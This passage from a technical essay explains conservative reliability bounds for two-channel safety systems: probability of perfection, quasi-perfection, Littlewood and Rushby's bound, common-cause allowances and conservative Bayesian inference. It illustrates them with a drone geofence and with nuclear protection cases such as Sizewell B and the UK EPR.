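| Reactor protection | 60 | 0.94 | 0.9994 | 0.999994 | 0.99999994 | at least 0.90 |
| Critical system in an airliner type | 3.6 million | about 0 | about 0 | 0.70 | 0.996 | at least 0.90 |
| Critical system in a car model | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 | at least 0.90 |

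For the reactor, a pfd of 10⁻³ gives a better result than a 10% pnp, and testers can support that pfd with a few thousand demands. For the airliner, even a pfd of 10⁻⁷ leaves a 30% chance of at least one failure, and for the car, a pfd of 10⁻⁹ leaves a 95% chance. In these two cases, a modest belief in perfection gives a better result than a pfd too small to demonstrate by testing.

However, a pnp does not measure how often an imperfect program fails. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic faults. Hardly anyone would accept it if it would fail on 1% of flights in the other 10% of cases.

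Real software has had faults this serious. Bertolino and Strigini mention that the first Space Shuttle software had a bug that caused a synchronisation error at start-up with a probability above one in 100. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. Even one realistic test can reveal a defect like Ariane's. Developers who claim perfection therefore still need moderate testing to show that the program would not fail often if the claim were wrong.

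### Quasi-perfection

A guard that fails once in 10¹² demands is as good as a perfect one for most purposes. Zhao and colleagues therefore introduced *quasi-perfection* in 2017. A guard is quasi-perfect if its pfd is below a small number ε, which engineers can choose so that a failure is unlikely over the life of the system or fleet.

Their example is one channel of a reactor's protection system, with about two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in these 100 demands, ε must satisfy (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰ = 0.99, which gives ε ≈ 10⁻⁴. For the same chance over the three billion trips in the table's last row, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹². A guard with a pfd of 10⁻¹² is therefore quasi-perfect for both uses, but it isn't perfect because its pfd is above zero.

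The main benefit of claiming only quasi-perfection is that an assessor does not have to determine whether a guard that has run for a long time without failure is perfect or has a tiny pfd. An assessor cannot tell these apart from the run alone, and Zhao and colleagues had found that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests need not increase confidence in perfection.

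But quasi-perfection supports a weaker claim than perfection. The survival bound becomes the probability of quasi-perfection multiplied by (1 − ε)ᵀ, which falls as T grows. With 99% confidence that the reactor guard is quasi-perfect and ε = 10⁻⁴, the chance of surviving 100 demands is at least 98%, but the bound for 10,000 demands is only 36%. A quasi-perfect guard may also stop being quasi-perfect in a new environment with the same range of demands, if the demands on which it fails are more common there.

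Quasi-perfection is also much easier to demonstrate for some systems than for others. Demonstrating the reactor's ε of 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes only about 30,000 failure-free demands. Demonstrating the cars' ε would take nearly a trillion trips, so their developers would have to rely mainly on the simplicity of the design and the analysis behind it, as they would for a claim of perfection.

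## The bound on failures when the guard may be perfect

At Sizewell B, either protection system alone could shut down the reactor, so protection would be lost only if both failed on the same demand. Together they needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷. Engineers could justify 10⁻³ for the primary system, which was complex partly because it also tested its own hardware and managed its spare equipment. The simple, hard-wired secondary system had to provide the remaining factor of 10,000.

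*The use of proof in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000) describes how the safety case seems to have arrived at this factor. Its developers accepted that the two systems might not fail independently. But they claimed only a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for the secondary system, which they considered very pessimistic for such a simple design. They relied on this pessimism to make up for any dependence, and multiplied 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴.

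Littlewood objected that nobody knew how much dependence there was to make up for. Even if the secondary system were ten times better than claimed, with a pfd of 10⁻⁵, all its failures could fall on demands where the primary system also failed. The pair's pfd would then be 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times too high. Zhao and colleagues had also seen people argue that a conservative claim could make up for dependence, and they call this a comparison between apples and oranges.

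*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) had already rejected claims of extremely high reliability that depend on two software systems failing independently. The study group behind the report, which advised the British government on nuclear safety, thought that some plants might need a very simple back-up, perhaps a hard-wired one. The group found it plausible to claim freedom from some kinds of design fault only for such a simple system.

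British nuclear engineers still pair systems this way. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), recommends that when diverse systems perform the most important safety functions and one is computer-based, another should not be. The guide gives 10⁻⁴ as the lowest pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. The planned Rolls-Royce small modular reactor has a programmable system with a target of 10⁻³ and a hard-wired one with a target of 10⁻⁴, the same figures as at Sizewell B. According to ONR's *Generic design assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024), the risk calculation again multiplies the two figures, so the designers have to show that the systems are fully independent. Another small reactor, the Holtec SMR-300, had a computer-based back-up system, but ONR's *Generic Design Assessment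 of the Holtec SMR-300* (2025) records the designer's commitment to move it to a platform without computers.

### The derivation

Littlewood proposed describing the guard by its probability of non-perfection (pnp) instead of its pfd. Let pA be the primary system's pfd and pB the guard's pnp, and assume for now that both are known exactly.

The geofence is either perfect or imperfect, and each time the drone reaches its boundary, the flying software either fails or does not. If the software succeeds, the drone stays inside whether or not the geofence is perfect. If the software fails and the geofence is perfect, the geofence stops the drone. The drone can therefore leave only if the software fails on that arrival and the geofence is imperfect.

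Even then, the imperfect geofence may work this time. Nobody knows how often it would work, so Littlewood assumed the worst: an imperfect guard fails whenever the primary system does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB.

In 2000, Littlewood obtained a simple product by assuming that the primary system's failures are independent of the guard's imperfection. He thought this more plausible than assuming that two systems fail independently. He added that an assessor who disagreed could instead use a cautious value for the conditional probability.

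Littlewood and Rushby replaced the assumption with an argument in 2012. Because imperfection is the same on every arrival, someone who learns that the geofence is imperfect learns nothing about whether this particular arrival is a windy one, so the probability that the flying software fails on it is still pA. Learning that the geofence had *failed* on this arrival would be different, because it would suggest that the arrival was difficult. The conditional probability is therefore just pA, and

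P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this step by adding a second urn to their urn of possible guards. Each ball in the second urn is a demand, and it is black if the primary system fails on that demand. The whole system can fail only if the balls drawn from both urns are black, and the two draws are independent.

The difficulty function leads to the same bound. Every geofence that fails on arrival x is imperfect, so the geofence's difficulty function, θ_B(x), is at most pB, however hard x is. When the flying software fails on an arrival, the chance that the geofence fails too is therefore at most pB, and there is no need to estimate a covariance.

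### The numbers

Suppose the flying software has a pfd of 10⁻³ and the geofence has a pnp of 10⁻², and we run 100,000 trials, each with a newly developed geofence and one random arrival. On average, the trials divide as follows.

| Flying software on this arrival | Geofence | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Perfect | 98,901 | Drone stays inside |
| Succeeds | Imperfect | 999 | Drone stays inside |
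| Fails | Perfect | 99 | Geofence stops the drone |
| Fails | Imperfect | 1 | Drone may leave |

The pair's pfd is at most one in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. The developers would need about 300,000 arrivals without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence by testing the pair directly. They need only about 3,000 to support the flying software's pfd of 10⁻³, but they also need evidence for the geofence's pnp, which has to come mostly from other sources.

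A pfd of 10⁻² for the geofence would not give the same result. If the developers knew only that the two pfds were 10⁻³ and 10⁻², the pair's pfd could be anything from zero to 10⁻³. At Sizewell B, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for the secondary system guaranteed only that the pair's pfd was at most 10⁻⁴, whereas a pnp of 10⁻⁴ would have given the required 10⁻⁷. But a pnp is harder to justify than a pfd of the same size. A pnp of 10⁻⁴ implies an average pfd of 10⁻⁴ or less, but the reverse does not hold, because a guard known to fail once in 10,000 demands is certainly imperfect.

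The figure of 10⁻⁵ is an average over the geofences that the process might produce, and the developers have only one of them. It has a 99% chance of being perfect, in which case the drone never leaves. If it is imperfect, then in the worst case it is useless, and the drone leaves on one arrival in 1,000. Over 10,000 arrivals, the chance of at least one escape is at most about 1%, not the 10% you would get by multiplying 10⁻⁵ by 10,000. But if the geofence is imperfect, there could be about ten escapes.

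If pB were zero, the system could never fail, however bad the primary system was. Littlewood points out that engineers could then stop treating the primary system as critical, although it would still handle almost every demand. He did not expect anyone to achieve such certainty in practice.

### Testing the premises

The only deliberately pessimistic premise is that an imperfect guard fails whenever the primary system does. If an imperfect geofence actually fails on only a tenth of the arrivals where the flying software fails, the pair's pfd is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵. An assessor cannot easily use the lower figure, because it requires knowing how often the two channels fail together, which the bound was meant to make unnecessary.

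The remaining premises have no such margin. If one of them is false, the true pfd may be higher than pA × pB.

**Either channel alone is enough.** This may not have been entirely true of Sizewell B. While the design was still in development, a minister told the British Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults in the plant, but the secondary system only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The reactor would depend on the primary system alone for the rarest faults.

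Such gaps can matter even if rare. Suppose the guard does not cover one demand in 1,000. A primary system with an overall pfd of 10⁻³ might fail on all of these demands and no others, and the pair's pfd would then also be 10⁻³. Strictly, a guard that does not cover some demands is certainly imperfect. Engineers can still apply the bound to the demands the guard covers, but they need separate evidence that the primary system handles the rest.

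The premise also requires that a faulty guard cannot cause harm when the primary system is working. This is usually reasonable for a reactor, since an unnecessary shutdown leaves it in a safe state. A faulty geofence, however, might override flying software that was correctly turning the drone back, and steer the drone out of its airspace. In the table, the software succeeds alongside an imperfect geofence in 999 trials. If the geofence caused an escape in 1% of these, it would add about ten escapes to the one that the bound allows.

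*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, an independent account of the method, therefore lists a guaranteed safe state among its conditions. If the guard is to act only when the primary system has failed, the method also requires a perfect way of detecting that failure. The geofence avoids this second requirement by checking the drone's position instead of whether its software is working. But it still needs somewhere safe to send the drone, and an airliner in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping.

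**Perfection rules out failure on every demand.** A geofence with a valid proof of correctness can still fail, because the proof can rest on a wrong specification. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reject replacing pB with the probability that the proof contains a mistake, although that probability is easier to estimate and a proof's validity, like perfection, does not change from one arrival to the next.

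For example, suppose the chance of a flawed proof is 10⁻³ and the chance of a critical mistake in the specification is 10⁻². Counting only the risk of a flawed proof gives a bound of 10⁻⁶ for the drone. Counting both risks gives a pnp of up to 1.1 × 10⁻² and a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 11 times higher.

**The guard's imperfection does not make the primary system more likely to fail.** This assumption holds if the flying software behaves the same way whichever geofence is installed. Its developers can help ensure this by giving the software no information about the geofence. The assumption would not hold for a primary system that learned to exploit gaps in its guard. If the flying software failed on 1% of arrivals instead of 0.1% when the geofence was imperfect, the bound would rise from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴.

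The premise is also easier to accept when pA and pB are known. An assessor who is unsure of them may take a failure of the flying software as a sign that both teams misunderstood the requirements, and so become less confident in the geofence.

**Little equipment connects the channels.** The derivation covers only the two channels, so Littlewood and Rushby want as little equipment coordinating them as possible. The drone needs at least a switch that passes control from the flying software to the geofence's guidance system. If the switch disconnects both from the motors on one arrival in 10,000, and the drone drifts out of its airspace each time, the switch adds 10⁻⁴ to the pair's pfd, ten times the product of pA and pB.

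Such machinery defeated a guard in the Airbus A340 fuel emergency, where the warning computer's settings suppressed the separate fuel-level alarm. The designers of the Rolls-Royce reactor compared the technologies of its two protection systems. ONR's inspector found their method helpful but asked them to extend the comparison to the sensors, actuators, supporting systems and any operator actions on which the protection also depends.

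### When the guard is only quasi-perfect

The bound changes if the developers claim only that the geofence is quasi-perfect, with a pfd of at most e. Let pB now be the probability that the geofence is *not* quasi-perfect. Zhao and colleagues consider the same four combinations. The two in which the flying software succeeds are still harmless, and the one in which the software fails and the geofence is not quasi-perfect still contributes at most pA × pB.

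The difference comes when the flying software fails and the geofence is quasi-perfect, because the geofence may now fail as well. Its failures are very rare, but they may all fall on arrivals where the flying software fails too. The chance that both fail can therefore be as high as the geofence's own pfd, which is at most e. Multiplying e by pA would assume that the two fail independently. Since the geofence is quasi-perfect with probability 1 − pB, the full bound is

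P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ e(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

Setting e to zero gives the original bound. The following table keeps pA at 10⁻³ and pB at 10⁻² and varies only e.

| Largest pfd that counts as quasi-perfect (e) | First term | Bound on the pair's pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.99 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 (perfect) | 0 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |

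With e at 10⁻⁴, the first term is about ten times the product, so making the flying software more reliable hardly lowers the bound. Even if the software never failed in tests and the developers could justify a pA of 10⁻⁵, the bound would fall only from 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ to about 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. With e at 10⁻⁶, the first term adds only 10% to the product. In practice pB would change from row to row, because a guard is more likely to meet a loose limit than a strict one. A developer who chooses a smaller e therefore has to accept a larger pB or find better evidence.

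An e of 10⁻⁴ gave a reactor guard a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands, but it is much too large for a target like Sizewell B's. To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁷ with a pB of 10⁻² or less, e would have to be no more than about 10⁻⁷, however reliable the primary system was. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30 million failure-free demands.

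## Doubts about the numbers and causes of failure that both channels share

Using the bound pA × pB requires knowing both numbers, and nobody does. Even after 3,000 failure-free test arrivals, the flying software's pfd could be 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻² if the tests were unrealistic. The geofence's pnp is even less certain. An assessor therefore considers a range of values for each number and thinks some more likely than others.

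### Linked beliefs

To give the chance that the drone escapes on its next arrival at the boundary, the assessor has to average pA × pB over all these possible values:

E[pA × pB] = E[pA] × E[pB] + Cov(pA, pB).

This looks like the formula for two fallible channels, but here the covariance describes the assessor's beliefs instead of the difficulty of the demands. The covariance is positive if the assessor thinks that when the flying software is worse than expected, the geofence probably is too.

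Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an assessor who sees channel A fail in testing and begins to wonder whether its developers understood the requirements. If the guard's developers worked from the same requirements, the assessor also becomes less sure that the guard is perfect.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that both of the drone's teams worked from a wrong stopping distance. If they did, the flying software will fail often, and the geofence has a 50% chance of being imperfect because its safety margin may not cover the error.

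| Stopping distance | Assessor's probability | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 99% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wrong | 1% | 5 × 10⁻² | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Average | | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻² | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and their product is 10⁻⁵. The assessor's actual probability of an escape is 25 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the stopping distance is wrong.

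If the flying software fails on its first test arrival, the probability of a wrong stopping distance rises from 1% to about 50% by Bayes' theorem. The probability that the geofence is imperfect also rises, from 1% to about 25%, even though nobody has tested it.

### A separate allowance for shared causes

An assessor could in principle assign a probability to every combination of pA and pB, but few people could do this reliably. Littlewood and Rushby look for a simpler method by asking why the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB would be linked. They see only two possible reasons: some demands are harder than others, or the channels share a cause of failure.

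They argue that difficulty should not link the beliefs about the flying software and the geofence. The flying software may fail more often in wind, but the belief about the geofence concerns whether it would fail on any arrival at all, and a machine-checked proof covers windy and calm arrivals equally. Some parts of the geofence may take more work to verify, but this should not change an assessor's estimate of the flying software's pfd, because that estimate comes from realistic random tests.

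The argument is convincing for a guard with such a proof, but weaker if confidence in the guard comes mainly from people reading its code. If the flying software fails more often than expected because stopping in wind is harder than anyone thought, an assessor may reasonably suspect that the geofence's programmer misjudged the problem too.

That leaves shared causes, such as a wrong requirement, a false assumption about the surroundings or a sensor that both channels use. Littlewood and Rushby ask the assessor to set aside a probability, C, that some such fault exists. They then assume the worst about it: the primary system fails on every demand, the guard is certainly imperfect, and so the whole system always fails. If no such fault exists, the assessor has no reason left to link the two beliefs and can multiply the averages. Together these give

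P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB on the assumption that there is no shared fault. An assessor who finds it easier to give overall averages can use those and drop the factor (1 − C), which only makes the bound more cautious.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB:

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

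Littlewood and Rushby thought that an assessor could plausibly put the risk of a shared cause as low as 10⁻⁷. The two channels share little or no equipment, and the only requirements they have in common are the critical safety properties, which the developers examine more closely than anything else. Littlewood and Rushby chose a value 100 times larger so that C would also cover any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs.

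Even a C of 10⁻⁵ is demanding, because it requires being 99.999% sure that the requirements, assumptions and equipment common to both channels contain no serious fault. The assessor in the stopping-distance example is only 99% sure, so C is 10⁻² and the bound is also about 10⁻². This is 40 times the assessor's real probability of an escape, because a wrong stopping distance would not make the drone escape every time. Littlewood and Rushby argue for their value of C rather than estimating it from counts of shared faults in past systems. They also describe the Airbus A340 fuel emergency as essentially a common-cause failure, so such faults can survive in a certified airliner.

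Some shared causes act only on certain demands. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an earthquake so far beyond the design limits that both halves of a reactor's protection are almost certain to fail. The drone might have a single satellite receiver that serves both channels and gives a badly wrong position on one arrival in 100,000. For the next arrival, this has the same effect as a 10⁻⁵ probability that the requirements are wrong. Over 10,000 arrivals, however, the receiver creates a nearly 10% chance of at least one escape, whereas the doubt about the requirements adds at most 10⁻⁵, however long the drone flies. An assessor making a claim about a whole lifetime therefore has to estimate the two probabilities separately.

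### The ceiling that C imposes

Littlewood and Rushby think assessors with the right evidence could sometimes justify 10⁻⁴ for both PA and PB. The product would then be 10⁻⁸, close to what mass transit systems such as trains need. The following table shows that this helps little unless C also falls.

| C | PA | PB | PA × PB | Bound for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
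| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Better channels make the product 1,000 times smaller but only halve the bound, because C alone contributes 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Rushby interpret the ceiling in two ways. It may be a fair warning to be sceptical of claims of extreme dependability, especially those that need a tiny probability for shared causes. Or it may result from their own simplification. C covers both real shared faults, which may be very unlikely, and the loose links between an assessor's beliefs, which forced them to choose a larger value. They called for more research on a method that handles these separately, which might support a stronger claim.

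How far each interpretation applies depends on the system. The drone's designers can remove some shared causes of failure by giving the geofence its own receiver and its own survey of the boundary, but both channels must still use the same definition of a safe flight. If the permitted airspace includes the approach to a hospital helipad, the drone can endanger helicopters even when both channels work perfectly and keep it inside that airspace.

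### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) offers another way to avoid the problem of linked beliefs. Assessors state a claim about each channel and their confidence in each, but not how the two claims are related.

Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the method with an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴. If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below the product of the two bounds, 10⁻⁸. It can be higher only if at least one claim is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two doubts, 5% + 10% = 15%, whether or not the doubts are independent. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

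The rule doesn't limit how bad the system might be in the other 15% of cases. An assessor who doubts that pA is below 10⁻⁴ has not claimed that it is below 10⁻³ or any other figure. To calculate the expected pfd (probability of failure on the next demand), a cautious assessor therefore has to let each number go as high as 1 when the claim about it is false. If only one claim is false, the other still keeps the system's pfd below 10⁻⁴, but if both are false, the system may fail every time. The expected pfd depends heavily on the probability that both claims are false.

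| Relation between the doubts | Both claims true | One claim true | Neither true | Highest expected pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never both justified | 85% | 15% | 0% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Unrelated | 85.5% | 14% | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Overlapping as much as possible | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5 × 10⁻² |

An assessor who knows nothing about the relation has to use the lowest confidence in the table, 85%, and the highest expected pfd, 5 × 10⁻². The assessor can then be 85% confident that the drone escapes less than once in 100 million arrivals and still be unable to rule out a 1 in 20 chance that it escapes on the next one. Littlewood and Povyakalo note that their bound on the expected pfd is usually close to the smaller of the two doubts, which here is 5%.

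The confidence statement is still useful for questions about long operation. If the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸, the chance of an escape in a million arrivals is at most 1%, so the assessor can give the drone at least an 84% chance of getting through them all. The expected pfd does not give this probability. But a plant or aircraft has many subsystems, and Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that carrying a separate level of doubt for each one through the whole safety case could be very difficult.

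An assessor can lower the expected pfd by also stating weaker limits that they are certain of. Littlewood and Povyakalo had heard safety assessors say they were confident of one figure and certain of a weaker one. If the assessor in the example is also certain that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB below 10⁻¹, their formula reduces the highest expected pfd from 5 × 10⁻² to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. This certainty is hard to justify, because a requirement that both teams misunderstood could push both numbers above those limits, and C was meant to cover this kind of fault.

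Assessors who draw a full probability curve for each number face the same difficulty. Littlewood and Povyakalo give an example with 90% confidence that pA is below 10⁻³ and 90% confidence that pB is below 10⁻². With the curves chosen for the example, the assessor can be 90% confident that the system's pfd is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and its expected value is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁶. This is almost as good as multiplying the two bounds, but the curves assign practically no probability to either number being close to 1.

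### How much pessimism is enough

Engineers often try to deal with dependence by making each figure pessimistic before multiplying, as they did for Sizewell B. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes a more recent case. A protection system with two software channels needed a pfd of 10⁻⁶, and its engineers multiplied 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻², figures they considered very conservative. Nobody had shown that the pessimism in the figures outweighed the dependence between the channels.

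In their 2013 paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that when an assessor's beliefs about pA and pB are linked, multiplying the two averages won't give too low a figure if the assessor first raises each by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible values spread. In the stopping-distance example, the standard deviations are about five times the averages, so the assessor would multiply 5.9 × 10⁻³ by 5.9 × 10⁻² and get 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the true 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The small chance of a wrong stopping distance accounts for most of the spread, so an assessor who forgets it will also calculate too small a correction.

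No such rule covers two channels that are both certain to have faults, because an assessor who knows both pfds exactly still doesn't know how often the channels fail together. For these channels, the 2012 paper proposes that the assessor state how much they doubt that the pair is at least as reliable as independent channels would be, and reduce that doubt by testing the pair. Suppose the pfds are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the pair's pfd would be 10⁻⁷ if the channels failed independently. To support a claim of 10⁻⁶, an assessor with a 10% doubt needs 43,667 failure-free demands, and one with a 1% doubt needs 1,055. Without any prior belief, the assessor would need about three million.

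The saving depends on a doubt that is hard to justify. Littlewood and Povyakalo's only data came from Knight and Leveson's student programs. In 23 of 162 pairs (14%), the evidence showed that the programs failed together more often than independent ones would. Littlewood and Povyakalo admit that these programs were not comparable to a real protection system.

### Claim limits

Some regulators deal with such doubts by setting a *claim limit*, the lowest failure probability they will normally accept for a system, however good the evidence looks. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly use a limit of about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and that the nuclear regulator's 2006 principles recommended 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has since put a new edition of the principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), out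 for consultation.

Littlewood and Rushby interpret a claim limit as a judgement that some doubt about the requirements and other shared matters will always remain. The limit stops developers from arguing C down, one plausible step at a time, until it is too small to cover the links between beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby took their own figure of 10⁻⁵ from the practice of setting such limits. But a limit is a round number chosen in advance, so a system with a real common-cause probability of 10⁻⁷ gets the same limit as one with 10⁻⁵, and developers cannot claim the 10⁻⁹ per hour that civil aviation requires.

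Littlewood and Rushby cite similar caution in aviation. In a position paper, specialists from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe worried that no amount of careful development could give enough confidence that flight-critical software is free of faults, and they recommended diverse channels or simple designs. Littlewood and Rushby see this as a claim limit on any complex single-channel system.

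### The 10⁻⁹ claim for the UK EPR

The French companies EDF and AREVA sought British approval for the UK EPR, a reactor design that depended on a number beyond the limit. Its protection relied on two computer platforms. The companies' safety analysis gave a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for the common processing parts of one platform and 10⁻⁴ for the other, and claimed 10⁻⁹ for the combination.

The Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* rejected the two figures on which this reasoning was based. The 10⁻⁵ was beyond the normal limit of 10⁻⁴ for a computer-based system, and the other figure was at that limit. The inspector thought both would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The combined claim of 10⁻⁹ was also 100 times stronger than the 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B, where one of the two systems was not computer-based. As far as the inspector knew, the developers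 of one EPR platform had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems.

The comparison with Sizewell B is a little awkward for the regulator, because 10⁻⁷ is itself 100 times lower than the recommended limit for common-cause failures. The Health and Safety Executive puts the claim for Sizewell B's computerised system alone at 10⁻⁴, whereas Littlewood and Rushby put it at 10⁻³.

There were good reasons to expect shared causes of failure in the EPR. The same company had originally developed both platforms, and the systems had many connections to each other. Less critical systems could send signals to the main protection system, so a fault in one of them might have disabled the main system.

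The companies then studied the effect of using more modest figures and found that almost any reduction in claimed reliability would raise the plant's estimated risk close to, or above, the regulator's basic safety levels. The safety case therefore depended on reliability figures that the plant's designers could not justify. Littlewood and Rushby's bound could not have helped, because it applies only to a guard simple enough to be possibly perfect, and both platforms were too complex.

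EDF and AREVA reduced the claims for the two platforms to 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² and changed the design so that the main protection system could send network signals to less critical systems but not receive signals from them. They also added a back-up system that did not use computers, with a claimed pfd of 10⁻³. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted in its *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) that these changes dealt with the main concerns.

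Multiplying the three new figures gives 10⁻⁹ again, so the regulator still had to ask about dependence. It required the companies to justify the figures for the systems both separately and in combination, and to show that the systems were diverse and independent.

In the design, the new back-up system and both computer platforms received some of their sensor signals through the same signal-processing equipment, parts of which used computers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation identified this equipment as a potential common cause of failure and asked for detailed evidence of its reliability. If the equipment failed on one demand in 100,000, and each failure disabled all three systems, the reactor's protection would have a pfd of at least 10⁻⁵, even if the systems never failed for any other reason.

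## Failure-free operation as evidence that a guard is perfect

The bounds on a guarded system's failures all depend on the guard's probability of non-perfection (pnp). If the drone's geofence has handled 10,000 arrivals at the boundary without failing, how much more confident should an assessor be that it is perfect?

The record has to be about the geofence itself. If the operator knows only that the drone never escaped in 10,000 arrivals, and the flying software fails on one arrival in 1,000, then only about ten of those arrivals tested the geofence. To count all 10,000, the developers have to check whether the geofence would have acted correctly on each one.

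### Updating a belief in perfection

Let θ be the assessor's probability, before the run, that the geofence is perfect. A perfect geofence is certain to get through n arrivals without failing, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(perfect, after n successes) = θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × P(n successes, if imperfect)).

Suppose θ is 90% and the assessor knows that an imperfect geofence would fail on one arrival in 1,000. After 1,000 successes, the probability of perfection is 96%, and after 10,000 it is 99.9995%. If an imperfect geofence would fail on only one arrival in a million, it has a 99% chance of handling 10,000 arrivals without failure, so 10,000 successes raise the probability of perfection only from 90% to 90.1%.

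In practice the assessor doesn't know how often an imperfect geofence would fail. The assessor can then use *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), which means stating a few beliefs and calculating the least favourable conclusion that any prior distribution consistent with them would give.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to perfection in 2015. In one of their examples, the assessor is 90% confident that a system is perfect and thinks there is a 5% chance that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is above 10⁻³. That leaves 5% for a pfd somewhere between zero and 10⁻³. The least favourable prior puts this 5% immediately above zero, where no test would ever reveal a failure. If x is the probability of a pfd above y, the lowest probability of perfection after n successes is

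θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ).

With these figures, confidence in perfection is 92.9% after 1,000 successes and 94.7% after 10,000, and it never goes higher. An endless run rules out a pfd above 10⁻³, but the 5% belief in near-perfection remains alongside the 90% belief in perfection, and 90/95 is 94.7%. If the assessor states only the 90% and doesn't say how bad an imperfect system might be, all of the other 10% can be belief in a pfd just above zero. Confidence in perfection then stays at 90% however long the run lasts.

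### Ruling out unreasonable beliefs

Zhao and colleagues thought this result too pessimistic to be useful, and asked whether any sensible assessor would hold the beliefs that produce it. Someone might well think that a program has a 50% chance of being perfect, but hardly anyone would say that, if it is imperfect, there is a 20% chance that its pfd is exactly 0.1234. Zhao and colleagues therefore excluded priors that concentrate probability at single points above zero. They allowed exceptions for events such as leap seconds, which occur at a known frequency and have crashed real systems.

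For example, they required the imperfect part of the prior to follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This alone hardly helped, because some beta curves are U-shaped and rise without limit near zero, so they then excluded these. The table gives the lowest probability of perfection for the same assessor at each stage.

| Successful demands | Any prior | Any beta curve | Beta curves that are not U-shaped |
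|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 94.7% | 94.8% | 99.9% |

The assessor has to agree to these exclusions before seeing the test results, because agreeing to them afterwards would amount to changing one's beliefs to get a better answer. Zhao and colleagues also accept that a regulator might reject the beta family as too restrictive.

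Most of the rise in confidence depends on the least favourable curve in the last column giving only about a 0.07% chance that the system is imperfect with a pfd below 10⁻⁵. But faults that survive careful development are often the ones that almost never cause a failure. An assessor who expects any faults in a simple, well-checked geofence to be of this kind should not accept the curve.

### The record of earlier products

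A company that has built many similar guards can also use their record as evidence. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses the record of earlier products to learn about the process that made them. The unknown in its model is the share of the process's products that are perfect.

Suppose 50 earlier products have all run without failure, and that any imperfect one would have failed by now. A process that makes perfect products 90% of the time would have a 0.5% chance of producing this record, compared with 61% for one that makes them 99% of the time. The record is therefore strong evidence for the 99% process over the 90% one.

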